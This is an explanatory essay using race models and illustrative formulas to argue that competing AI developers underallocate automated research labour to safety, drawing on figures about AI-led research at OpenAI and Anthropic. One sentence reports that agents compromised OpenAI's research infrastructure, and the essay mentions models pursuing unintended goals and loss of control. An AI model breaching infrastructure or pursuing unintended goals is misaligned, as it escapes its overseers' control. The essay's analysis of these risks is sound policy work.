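# Why Competing AI Developers Underallocate Automated Research Labour to Safety

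## What developers divide, and what counts as too little

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own AI systems for a growing part of the research behind the next ones. A company with these automated researchers has to divide them between capability research, which makes AI systems more capable, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, for instance by finding out whether a model pursues goals its developers never intended. Many people in the field, including some at the companies, worry that competition distorts this choice. A developer that moves researchers to safety slows down and risks losing its position to a rival that does not, so all of them may end up doing less safety research than they would have chosen together. Fist and Khan, two analysts at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, list this pressure among the factors that could make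 a loss of control over AI more likely. Whether the worry is right depends a good deal on what "too little" safety research means.

### Research labour that runs on chips

Automated research labour is research work done by AI systems. The workers are agents, copies of a language model that write code, launch experiments and read the results, sometimes for hours without help. They consume compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) in two ways, because the agents themselves run on chips and so do the experiments they start. The economist Li Gan builds his model of racing laboratories on this scarcity. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes each developer's choice as

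*i* + *x* + *s* = 1,

where *i* is the fraction of compute that serves customers, *x* the fraction that goes to capability research and *s* the fraction that goes to safety research. Whatever one use gains, the others lose.

The safety share is the fraction of a developer's resources that goes to making AI systems safe. Its value depends on which resources are counted, so these need to be stated. A developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers has a safety share of 5 percent of all compute, but about 9 percent of research compute (5 out of 55).

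Moving human researchers from one field to another takes hiring or retraining, whereas an agent needs only a different assignment. Compute can also move quickly. In early August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra to high-security environments, on preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models in the training and experiments it analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls stays "valuable and flexible". However, most of these chips seem to have moved from training one model to training others, so the episode is evidence of how quickly compute can move but doesn't show whether OpenAI was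 ready to move it into safety. The preceding weeks come closer to showing that, because OpenAI used most of its much reduced Astra-class compute to test safety and security improvements after agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July.

It is less certain that agents are as good at safety research as at other AI research. Fist and Khan cite an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent performance improvement, against 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar time budget. But agents do best where someone can check the answer, and much safety research has no known answer to check against. OpenAI's staff interviews offer weak evidence that agents contribute less to safety research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who work on pretraining,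 the first and largest stage of training a model, had begun to develop ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while those who work on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. Researchers who work on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, also credited every idea they named to people, so the difference is not simply between safety and capability research.

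### How much of the research AI systems do in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI at least collaborated on it, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's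 most-used internal platform.

The 26 percent figure depends on a good deal of judgement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Claude models were therefore assessing Claude's own work, using records that only Anthropic holds. The index also measures work rather than results, so a quarter of the tasks may not account for a quarter of the progress.

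In the same month, OpenAI made a different kind of claim, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure describes how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

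OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that between March and October, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, which is roughly what the company gave up if it could have sold the same capacity.

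The one outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, which spent August to October inside Anthropic. According to its conclusions, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, working mainly as an assistant to people. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

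A doubling is also far less than the speed-up Anthropic employees reported. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they put it at as much as 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Some gap between individual speed-up and overall progress is to be expected, because experiments still take compute however quickly someone writes the code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double.

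### Why the split matters most in crunch time

Crunch time is the period in which AI does most AI research and the most dangerous capabilities are close. It has not quite begun by Anthropic's index, because Claude leads only a quarter of the work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, the step beyond the intern, by March 2028. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, though they cited it before METR published its findings at Anthropic.

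The split matters more in this period because the two kinds of research yield benefits differently. Capability research compounds. Better models do better research, so this month's capability work speeds up next month's. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

To compare the two, the race models measure danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Unlike probabilities, monthly hazards can be added exactly. In Gan's example, the hazard stays at 1 percent a month. Over twelve months this adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has occurred earlier.

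If the dangerous stretch lasts six months at a hazard of 2 percent a month, the cumulative hazard is again 0.12 and the probability again about 11.3 percent. A safety finding that cuts the hazard by a third lowers the probability to 7.7 percent if it arrives before the stretch begins, but only to 9.5 percent if it arrives three months in. The delay halves the benefit, and the faster capabilities advance, the less calendar time a late finding has to help. In Gan's calibrated takeoff scenario, the second half of the climb in capability takes about 3 months out of 18.

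There is a serious argument for doing capability work first. If research agents are about to get much better, stronger agents could do the safety research afterwards with less effort. Gan's equations allow for this, since the amount that a month of safety research adds may depend on how capable the models are, although his calibration holds it constant. The argument works if the developer stops to let safety research catch up before the hazard peaks. A developer with a rival close behind will find it hardest to stop at that point, and it will have put off the research that would have made stopping less necessary.

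### Externalities and equilibrium

An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it, which the decider doesn't take into account. Suppose three developers each have a business worth 100, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three. Each can devote 30 percent of its research compute to safety or cut that share to 10 percent. Cutting lets a developer release products sooner, which is worth 2 to that developer, but it raises the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point. This lowers the expected value of each business by 1. The developer that cuts counts only its own gain and loss, and comes out ahead by 1. The other two lose 1 each, which is the externality, so the three together are worse off by 1.

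The table gives the payoff to one developer, measured against the case in which all three keep the higher share.

| Its own choice | Neither rival cuts | One rival cuts | Both rivals cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 30 percent | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Cut to 10 percent | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In every column, a developer scores 1 higher by cutting than by keeping 30 percent, whatever its rivals do. All three therefore cut, and each ends up at −1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A developer that went back to 30 percent alone would fall from −1 to −2. If none had cut, each would have been better off, at 0.

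The three developers could arrive at −1 even if none were reckless and all knew every number in the table. Rivalry alone does not produce this result. If a cut were worth only 0.5 to the developer that made it, none would cut, and the equilibrium would be the outcome they all prefer.

### Two benchmarks

Developers underallocate to safety when the safety share they reach in equilibrium is below some better share. The better share can be the one developers would choose jointly to maximize the sum of their payoffs, or the one that would be best for everyone affected, including customers and people who would suffer in a catastrophe but own no part of an AI company. Gan measures racing against a benchmark of the first kind, and notes that it differs from a social optimum because it leaves out benefits to consumers and losses outside the companies.

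A share can be too low for society even when it is not too low for the developers jointly. Suppose a cut in the example is worth 4 instead of 2. The developers now gain more from it than the 3 they lose, so they would choose the low share jointly as well as separately, and it is not too low by the joint benchmark. Suppose also that people outside the companies would lose 200 in a catastrophe. Their expected loss from each cut is then 2, the total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and the same low share is too low for society. Competition did not cause this shortfall, and a merger or an agreement among the developers would not remove it. If each cut also benefits customers by 3 because they get better products sooner, the total is +2 and the low share is right by both benchmarks. Fist and Khan cite such benefits, including new cures for diseases, as a reason not to slow AI progress lightly.

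So a low safety share is not by itself an underallocation. If compute beyond 6 percent were of no use to safety research, 6 percent would be enough, but if the joint choice were 50 percent, 30 percent would be too low. Safety can get too little time as well as too little labour. In Gan's game, each developer's safety share stays fixed at 5 percent of all compute and only the capability share varies. A developer that slows its capability research allows more months of learning from the same safety effort.

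The joint benchmark is easier to work with because it requires valuing only the developers' own stakes, not everyone else's. But it is a questionable measure of the public good, since a cartel also maximises joint profit. It is still useful here because the developers themselves would want to close any gap between the equilibrium and the joint choice.

Some of the developers' statements suggest that they believe in such a gap. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking for government support to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. Signing a letter is easy, though, and a company can praise a common limit without expecting one. Anthropic was more specific when it published its measurements of automation, agent oversight and compute allocation, adding that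 it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. It did not say which way the safety share would move, or how far.

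## How a shrinking lead lowers the leader's safety

The three developers in the example above were equals. In most races one developer is ahead, and the size of its lead may determine how much it can put into safety. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report is about teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and was written long before AI systems did any research. In its model, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would gain by overtaking it with fewer, and that point falls as the lead shrinks.

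### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It picks a safety level *s* between 0, no precautions at all, and 1, total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish. (In Gan's budget, *s* was a share of compute. Here it is a probability.)

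Because speed is capability minus safety, a team that drops from total safety to none gains as much speed as it would from one extra unit of capability.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team dislikes a rival's safe victory. (This *e* is unrelated to the constant *e* in the hazard formulas.) A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

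### What the runner-up would do

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader picks a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up the whole lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − lead. It would then win, with an AI that works with a probability of just under *s* − lead, and that is also what overtaking is worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, since the leader's AI works with probability *s* and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. The runner-up therefore stays behind if

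*s* − lead ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead/*e*. As long as the leader wins, its payoff equals its own safety level, so it wants the highest *s* that the runner-up will not undercut. It chooses lead/*e*, or 1 if lead/*e* is larger than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule in two sentences, without the inequality. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as the limiting case of a broader model. They also give the runner-up's choice of safety, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's. When the lead is smaller than *e*, this choice makes the two scores equal. The leader wins the tie, but would lose the race if it took any more precaution.

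At an enmity of 0.5 the rule gives these results:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the lead is 0.2 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. That would be worth more to the runner-up than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. The leader would then be left with a rival's AI that works 40 percent of the time, which is worth 0.2 to the leader. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, it would stay ahead and get 0.4.

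When two teams are exactly equal and one takes any precautions, the other can win by taking slightly fewer. The 2013 report describes this as a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the other. This continues until neither team takes any.

In this model's equilibrium, the race never changes who wins. The leader cuts its precautions only because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it. If both teams had taken full precautions, the same leader would have won by 0.2, receiving 1 instead of 0.4, and the runner-up would have received 0.5 instead of 0.2. Both teams would therefore have set safety at 1 if they had chosen jointly, so competition accounts for all of the shortfall in safety.

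Under this rule, at an enmity of 0.5, a lead can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without affecting safety, but each further drop of 0.1 lowers safety by 0.2. If the model is right, a developer that has kept its precautions while rivals gained on it may be about to drop them.

### Enmity and the number of teams

The same lead of 0.2 supports total safety at an enmity of 0.2, but a safety level of 0.2 at an enmity of 1. Enmity depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on hostility between the teams. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing towards superintelligence, and gives a safe win a value of 1, a safe loss a value of 1 − *W* and a catastrophe a value of −*C*. Rescaled to the 2013 payoffs, these values correspond to an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). If losing safely is worth nothing (*W* = 1), enmity is 1 when a catastrophe is no worse than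 losing (*C* = 0), 0.5 when *C* is 1 and 0.1 when *C* is 9.

The older model can already represent a catastrophe whose harm exceeds the value of winning, at low values of *e*, although Roussel and colleagues present this as a departure from it. The leader's safety depends on how much a team loses when a rival wins, relative to how much it loses in a disaster. A developer that considers a disaster worse therefore behaves as if it minded its rivals less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) instead addresses the loss from a rival's win, through a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits.

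Leads differ from race to race, so the 2013 report also works out an average risk. It draws each team's capability at random, with equal chances, between 0 and a maximum *µ*. When *µ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race. When it is small, a team gains more by skimping on precautions. The expected gap between the best and the second best of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1). If *µ* is no larger than *e*, the lead can never exceed *e*, so average safety is this expected gap divided by *e*, and the average probability of disaster is

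1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

If *µ* is larger than *e*, some leads are longer than total safety requires, and the excess buys nothing. The report then adds (*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) to the risk. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 53.1% | 67.2% |
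| 0.25 | 22.9% | 31.6% | 45.2% |

These figures assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that lower enmity always reduces the risk. Because *µ* and *e* appear in the formulas only as a ratio, halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling *µ*.

Extra teams raise the risk only because the top two of many teams are likely to be closer together than the top two of a few. A newcomer in fifth place doesn't change the lead, so it doesn't change the leader's safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to influence the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. That follows if each merger simply removes one random draw of capability. But if the second and third developers pooled their capabilities, they could end up closer to the leader, who would then take fewer precautions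 under the model's rule.

Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a crowded race is unlikely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the report's formula for this case gives a risk of 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. At *µ* = 1, however, the risk rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

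### How much depends on the assumptions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version of the report, draws policy lessons only on the condition that the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis". Researchers have since built several such models.

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, so the runner-up can match the leader's score and win by going just above it. Research is less predictable than that. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the higher score wins only with some probability, which rises with a decisiveness parameter *m*. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73 percent of the time with *m* = 10 and 60 percent with *m* = 4.

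Suppose two equally capable teams are in equilibrium at a safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *mδ*/4, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing. Its expected loss from the lower safety is *δ*/2, because it has a one-half chance of winning. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 2/(*em*), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.4 when *m* is 10 and a level of 1 when *m* is 4 or less. The certain disaster in the bottom row of the first table occurs only when the smallest advantage decides the winner.

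Chance also has a drawback, since a weaker team that has taken more risk sometimes wins. The first effect is usually larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, when capabilities are public, a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck. In their simulations, risk rises steeply with *m*, then falls slightly once *m* exceeds 20.

The link between lead and safety also holds when chance affects who wins. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state either pauses, with total safety, or races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The front state pauses against a racing rival only if the cost of catastrophe is high enough. With *W* = 1 and their lower level of uncertainty, their formulas put that threshold at 8.9 times the value of a safe win when the two states are level, but only about 1.4 times when the front state leads by 0.2. At that lead, the state behind keeps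 racing against a paused leader until the cost reaches about 3.6 times the value of a safe win. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, where the runner-up's threat lowers the leader's safety but is never carried out.

A laggard that acts on the threat can even reverse the effect of a shrinking lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races between states, a fairly capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. When it catches up, it has less reason to gamble, so the shared risk falls. When the two states are only moderately hostile, the laggard deploys the risky technology only after catching up, as the 2013 model would predict. That model covers the danger from a leader under pressure but omits the danger from a rival with little to lose.

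The original model assumes one winner, which leaves out another kind of risk. Losing teams' precautions also matter if several developers deploy powerful systems or test them along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total and find that risk goes up, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Gan's model goes further by having every developer add to one shared hazard.

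Two equal teams have less reason to cut their precautions to nothing when they share the prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams race over many rounds and divide the market in proportion to their speed. A slightly faster team therefore gains a slightly larger share, whereas in the original model it would take the whole prize. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes who bears the loss from a setback. The team that skipped the precautions loses what it has earned, which ought to make teams careful. Yet Bova and colleagues summarise the research on such races as finding that firms often ignore safety norms when no policy rewards compliance.

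The teams in the 2013 model choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If the danger is great enough, there is an equilibrium in which a leader holds back until its rival has caught up, and the two then advance together no faster than the threshold rises. In that equilibrium there is no risk when the lead is zero, the opposite of the bottom row in the table. The equilibrium exists because each firm can respond to the other, which one-time choices rule out. But safety in this model improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the model can explain how fast they advance but not how much research they devote to safety.

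One wartime project is weak evidence, but it suggests that a leader that cuts safety under pressure may not restore it when the pressure ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the nuclear race of the Second World War, in which fear of a German bomb led the United States to favour speed over safety. Citing Daniel Ellsberg's book on nuclear planning, they add that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. In either model, the leader would have restored its precautions once its only serious rival had dropped out.

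For automated research labour, the most important assumption is that safety only reduces speed, and does so at a fixed rate. The leader's safety is inversely proportional to that rate. If total safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the runner-up would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader could maintain safety of 2 × lead/*e*. Some precautions may not reduce speed at all, for instance because customers refuse to buy an unreliable product or because the same work makes a model easier to use. If this were true of the first 0.3 of safety, two equal teams would stop cutting at 0.3, since going lower would not make either of them faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an earlier race model in which investments in safety and in progress complement each other.

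The subtraction also obscures the developer's decision. A developer with thousands of research agents chooses what share of its research compute to devote to safety, not its probability of avoiding disaster. How much a given share reduces the danger, and how much it slows the developer, depend on what additional labour achieves in safety and capabilities research. The 2013 model has no research budget, so a lead of 0.2 cannot be used to judge whether devoting 9 percent of research compute to safety is too little.

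## Splitting one research budget between speed and safety

A simple formula can show how a developer divides research labour between speed and safety, and how rivals change the share that goes to safety. This illustrative formula does not come from a published model, and its numbers do not forecast what any company will do.

### A formula for the safety share

Developer *i* gives a share *s* of its research compute to safety and the rest, 1 − *s*, to capability research, which determines its speed. Its payoff is

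*P* · *s*^*a* · (1 − *s*)^*b*.

*P* is the developer's chance of winning the race, and a developer that loses gets nothing. The factor *s*^*a* represents the value of winning with a safer system. If the developer raises its safety share *s* by 1 percent (from 20 percent to 20.2 percent, say), this factor grows by about *a* percent. The factor (1 − *s*)^*b* represents the value of arriving early, which a developer would enjoy even without rivals, for instance because its revenue starts sooner.

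A developer's speed is its productivity times 1 − *s*. Its chance of winning, *P*, is its speed to the power *k*, divided by the sum of all developers' speeds, each raised to the power *k*. The exponent *k* is the decisiveness of the race. At *k* = 4, a developer that is 10 percent faster than its only rival wins 59 percent of the time.

To find the best share, suppose the developer raises *s* by a small amount *ds*. The safety factor grows by the proportion *a* · *ds*/*s*. Speed falls by the proportion *ds*/(1 − *s*), which costs the developer *b* times that much in early arrival and *k*(1 − *P*) times that much in its chance of winning. The 1 − *P* is there because a developer that is almost certain to win can gain little more from speed. At the best share the gain equals the two losses:

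*a*/*s* = (*b* + *k*(1 − *P*))/(1 − *s*),

and therefore

*s* = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*(1 − *P*)).

Suppose *a* = *b* = 1 and *k* = 4. A developer without rivals has *P* = 1 and gives 50 percent of its research compute to safety. Two equally matched developers each have *P* = 1/2 and give 25 percent. Four equally matched developers each give 20 percent.

If two rivals chose their shares jointly, both would put 50 percent into safety, since neither gains on the other when they change their shares together. Each one's payoff would be a third higher than at 25 percent, where they end up if they choose separately. If one expects the other to stay at 50 percent, its best choice is about 34 percent, which raises its chance of winning to 76 percent and halves the other's payoff. The other's best response is 27 percent, the first then drops to 26, and they settle at 25. This is the ratchet from the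 2013 model, except that it stops well short of zero, because halving an already small safety share also halves the value of winning, and at some point the extra speed is no longer worth that.

Unequal developers have different chances of winning, so their safety shares have to be solved for together. If one is twice as productive as the other, getting twice the speed from the same compute, it spends about 38 percent of its budget on safety and wins 84 percent of the time, while the follower spends about 19 percent. If the leader is only 1.2 times as productive, the shares are about 28 and 23 percent. A smaller lead therefore lowers the leader's share, as in the 2013 model, and raises the follower's, because the follower needs to gamble less to have a chance.

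The share of compute that developers give to safety depends as much on the exponents as on the rivalry. Suppose two equal developers each give 9 percent of their research compute to safety, and *b* is 1. If the race is very decisive (*a* = 1, *k* = 18), they would jointly prefer 50 percent. If the race is milder and extra safety labour achieves less (*a* = 0.3, *k* = 4), they would jointly prefer 23 percent. If safety labour achieves very little beyond a small amount (*a* = 0.1), they would choose 9 percent even with no race (*k* = 0). To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know what a further unit of safety labour achieves and how decisive the race is, as well as the share.

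### Does automated research make the race more decisive?

The next table keeps *a* and *b* at 1 and varies *k*. The follower's share is in brackets.

| Decisiveness *k* | Two equal developers | Four equal developers | Leader 1.2 times as productive | Leader twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 41% (39%) | 43% (38%) |
| 2 | 33% | 29% | 35% (32%) | 40% (29%) |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 28% (23%) | 38% (19%) |
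| 8 | 17% | 13% | 21% (14%) | 39% (11%) |
| 16 | 10% | 7% | 17% (7%) | 41% (6%) |

Greater decisiveness hurts safety most in close races. When one developer is twice as productive as its rival, greater decisiveness barely changes the share of its research budget it spends on safety, because it makes the developer's lead more secure as well as increasing the reward for speed. The rival's safety share falls from 38 percent to 6 percent.

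There is a good case that automation raises *k*. When AI does the research, a faster developer soon has better researchers, who make it faster still. In Gan's calibration, the same compute produces capability ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period, when AI surpasses human experts in every field, as at the start, when AI automates machine learning engineering. If one developer has half the leader's research compute throughout, Gan's equations imply that it finishes only 4.1 months after the leader but has covered just 44 percent of the climb when the leader finishes. A developer with a sixth less compute than the leader finishes one month late and has covered about 75 percent by then. If the prize goes to whoever has the much stronger system at a critical moment, small differences in speed matter a lot.

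Automation can also speed up the race without changing how decisive it is. In Gan's model, shortening the takeoff period to less than about 13 months while keeping the contest's sensitivity the same makes the laboratories race faster.

The best argument on the other side comes from the same calibration, in which a developer that halves its capability research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The time does not double to 36 months, for two reasons. Compute has square-root returns, so a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability. Installed compute also doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

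Gan's contest compares arrival dates, but its sensitivity can be converted into the formula's *k*. A developer that gains one month on two level rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to 35 percent. Putting 1 percent more compute into research (50.5 percent of all compute instead of 50) brings its arrival forward by less than two days. Together these imply a *k* of only about 0.4. With that *k*, the formula has three equal developers choosing a safety share of 44 percent, compared with 50 percent without a race. This is weak evidence about real races, because Gan set the sensitivity at the value that makes his laboratories choose the research share he had assumed. They race hard despite the low *k* because each also disregards most of the risk it adds, an effect the formula omits.

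A lead also lasts only until rivals can copy it. RAND, a US research organisation, describes a view of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people) in which early advantages tend to erode as rivals invest, imitate and shift resources. In the extreme case, Gan argues, if every developer immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead and there would be no contest to win. He adds that in practice developers publish late and keep some research private. Automated researchers could also speed up copying, since agents that can do a week of research in a day can presumably reproduce a rival's published result quickly.

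So automation probably widens the gap in capability between a leader and its followers more than the gap in months. The central question is which gap decides the race, and neither Gan's model nor the formula can settle it. The concern is greatest at the end of the takeoff period, because Gan's calibration places three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the last three months, when a lead of a few weeks would also give the largest capability advantage.

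### More developers sharing the same resources

The formula assumes that a developer loses nothing more when a rival causes a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, drop that assumption. In their model, firms also divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from speed to safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI and reduces the firm's chance of reaching it first. Doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

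Fragmentation, meaning more firms sharing the same total resources, makes this race both faster and more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter. In the illustrative formula, with *k* = 4 and a pool of 100 units of compute, a single developer puts 50 units into speed, two equal developers put in 75 between them, and four put in 80. Going from one developer to four raises total speed by more than half and cuts the compute for safety from 50 units to 20, even though total compute is unchanged.

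Most of the change comes from having a first rival. Going from one developer to two moves 25 units, while going from two to four moves only 5. This pattern depends on the formula, but it suggests that splitting a monopoly has a much larger effect than adding a fifth developer to a race of four.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Below that size, firms have a positive expected payoff from someone achieving AGI.

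Another illustrative example, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Every firm has the same research compute and gives a share *s* of it to safety. The first firm to reach AGI has a safe system with probability *s*. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm a payoff of −1, including firms that have left the race. The firms discount the future by 10 percent a year, and a firm that put all its compute into speed would need ten years on average to reach AGI alone. The last column gives the equilibrium risk if every firm has ten times the compute, so that this would take one year.

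| Firms | Expected payoff to each firm once AGI arrives | Probability of catastrophe once AGI arrives | The same with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.55 | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | +0.14 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | −0.15 | 27.4% | 29.1% |

The critical size here is three firms. With six, each firm has a one-in-six chance of winning a prize worth 1 but bears the full harm of any catastrophe, so on average each would be better off if AGI never arrived.

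However, none of the six firms leaves the race. A firm that stays has an expected payoff of −0.09, accounting for the time until AGI arrives. If it leaves, the other five keep racing and the danger hardly changes, but its expected payoff falls to −0.15 because it has given up its chance of the prize. All six would get 0 if nobody raced. Dziuda explains in the school's article that since a catastrophe would affect a firm either way, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

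*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. It treats deployment as an investment that an actor can delay, and finds a range of conditions under which actors deploy early even though the investment has a negative value. An actor suffers the loss from a shared catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys, so the loss cancels out when the actor compares going first with going second. In this model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens that range instead of deterring the actors.

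The cancellation is exact only if one developer's choice has no effect on the total risk. In the example, a firm that leaves lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 27.4 to 26.7 percent, so leaving is not worthwhile. A developer might have reason to leave if its departure would make the others much more careful, or if its system is the most dangerous one. The result also assumes that the firms cannot stop together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms can respond to each other's speed, the firms do not race forever if the risk is high enough.

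UChicago Harris presents negative-value racing as an explanation for why AI leaders warn about the dangers of their technology while spending billions to develop it. This could be right, but other explanations fit their behaviour equally well. A leader who thinks that AGI is very valuable and that rivals are careless would say and do the same things, but would see the race as having positive expected value. The theory becomes easier to test if a leader says the company would prefer that nobody build AGI, yet keeps trying to build it.

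### Why more compute can raise or lower the risk

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in expectation. Extra resources also lower the risk that AGI, once achieved, ends in doom if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but raise that risk if it is above. The school's article explains that when there are few firms, extra resources give them room to work on safety as well as capability.

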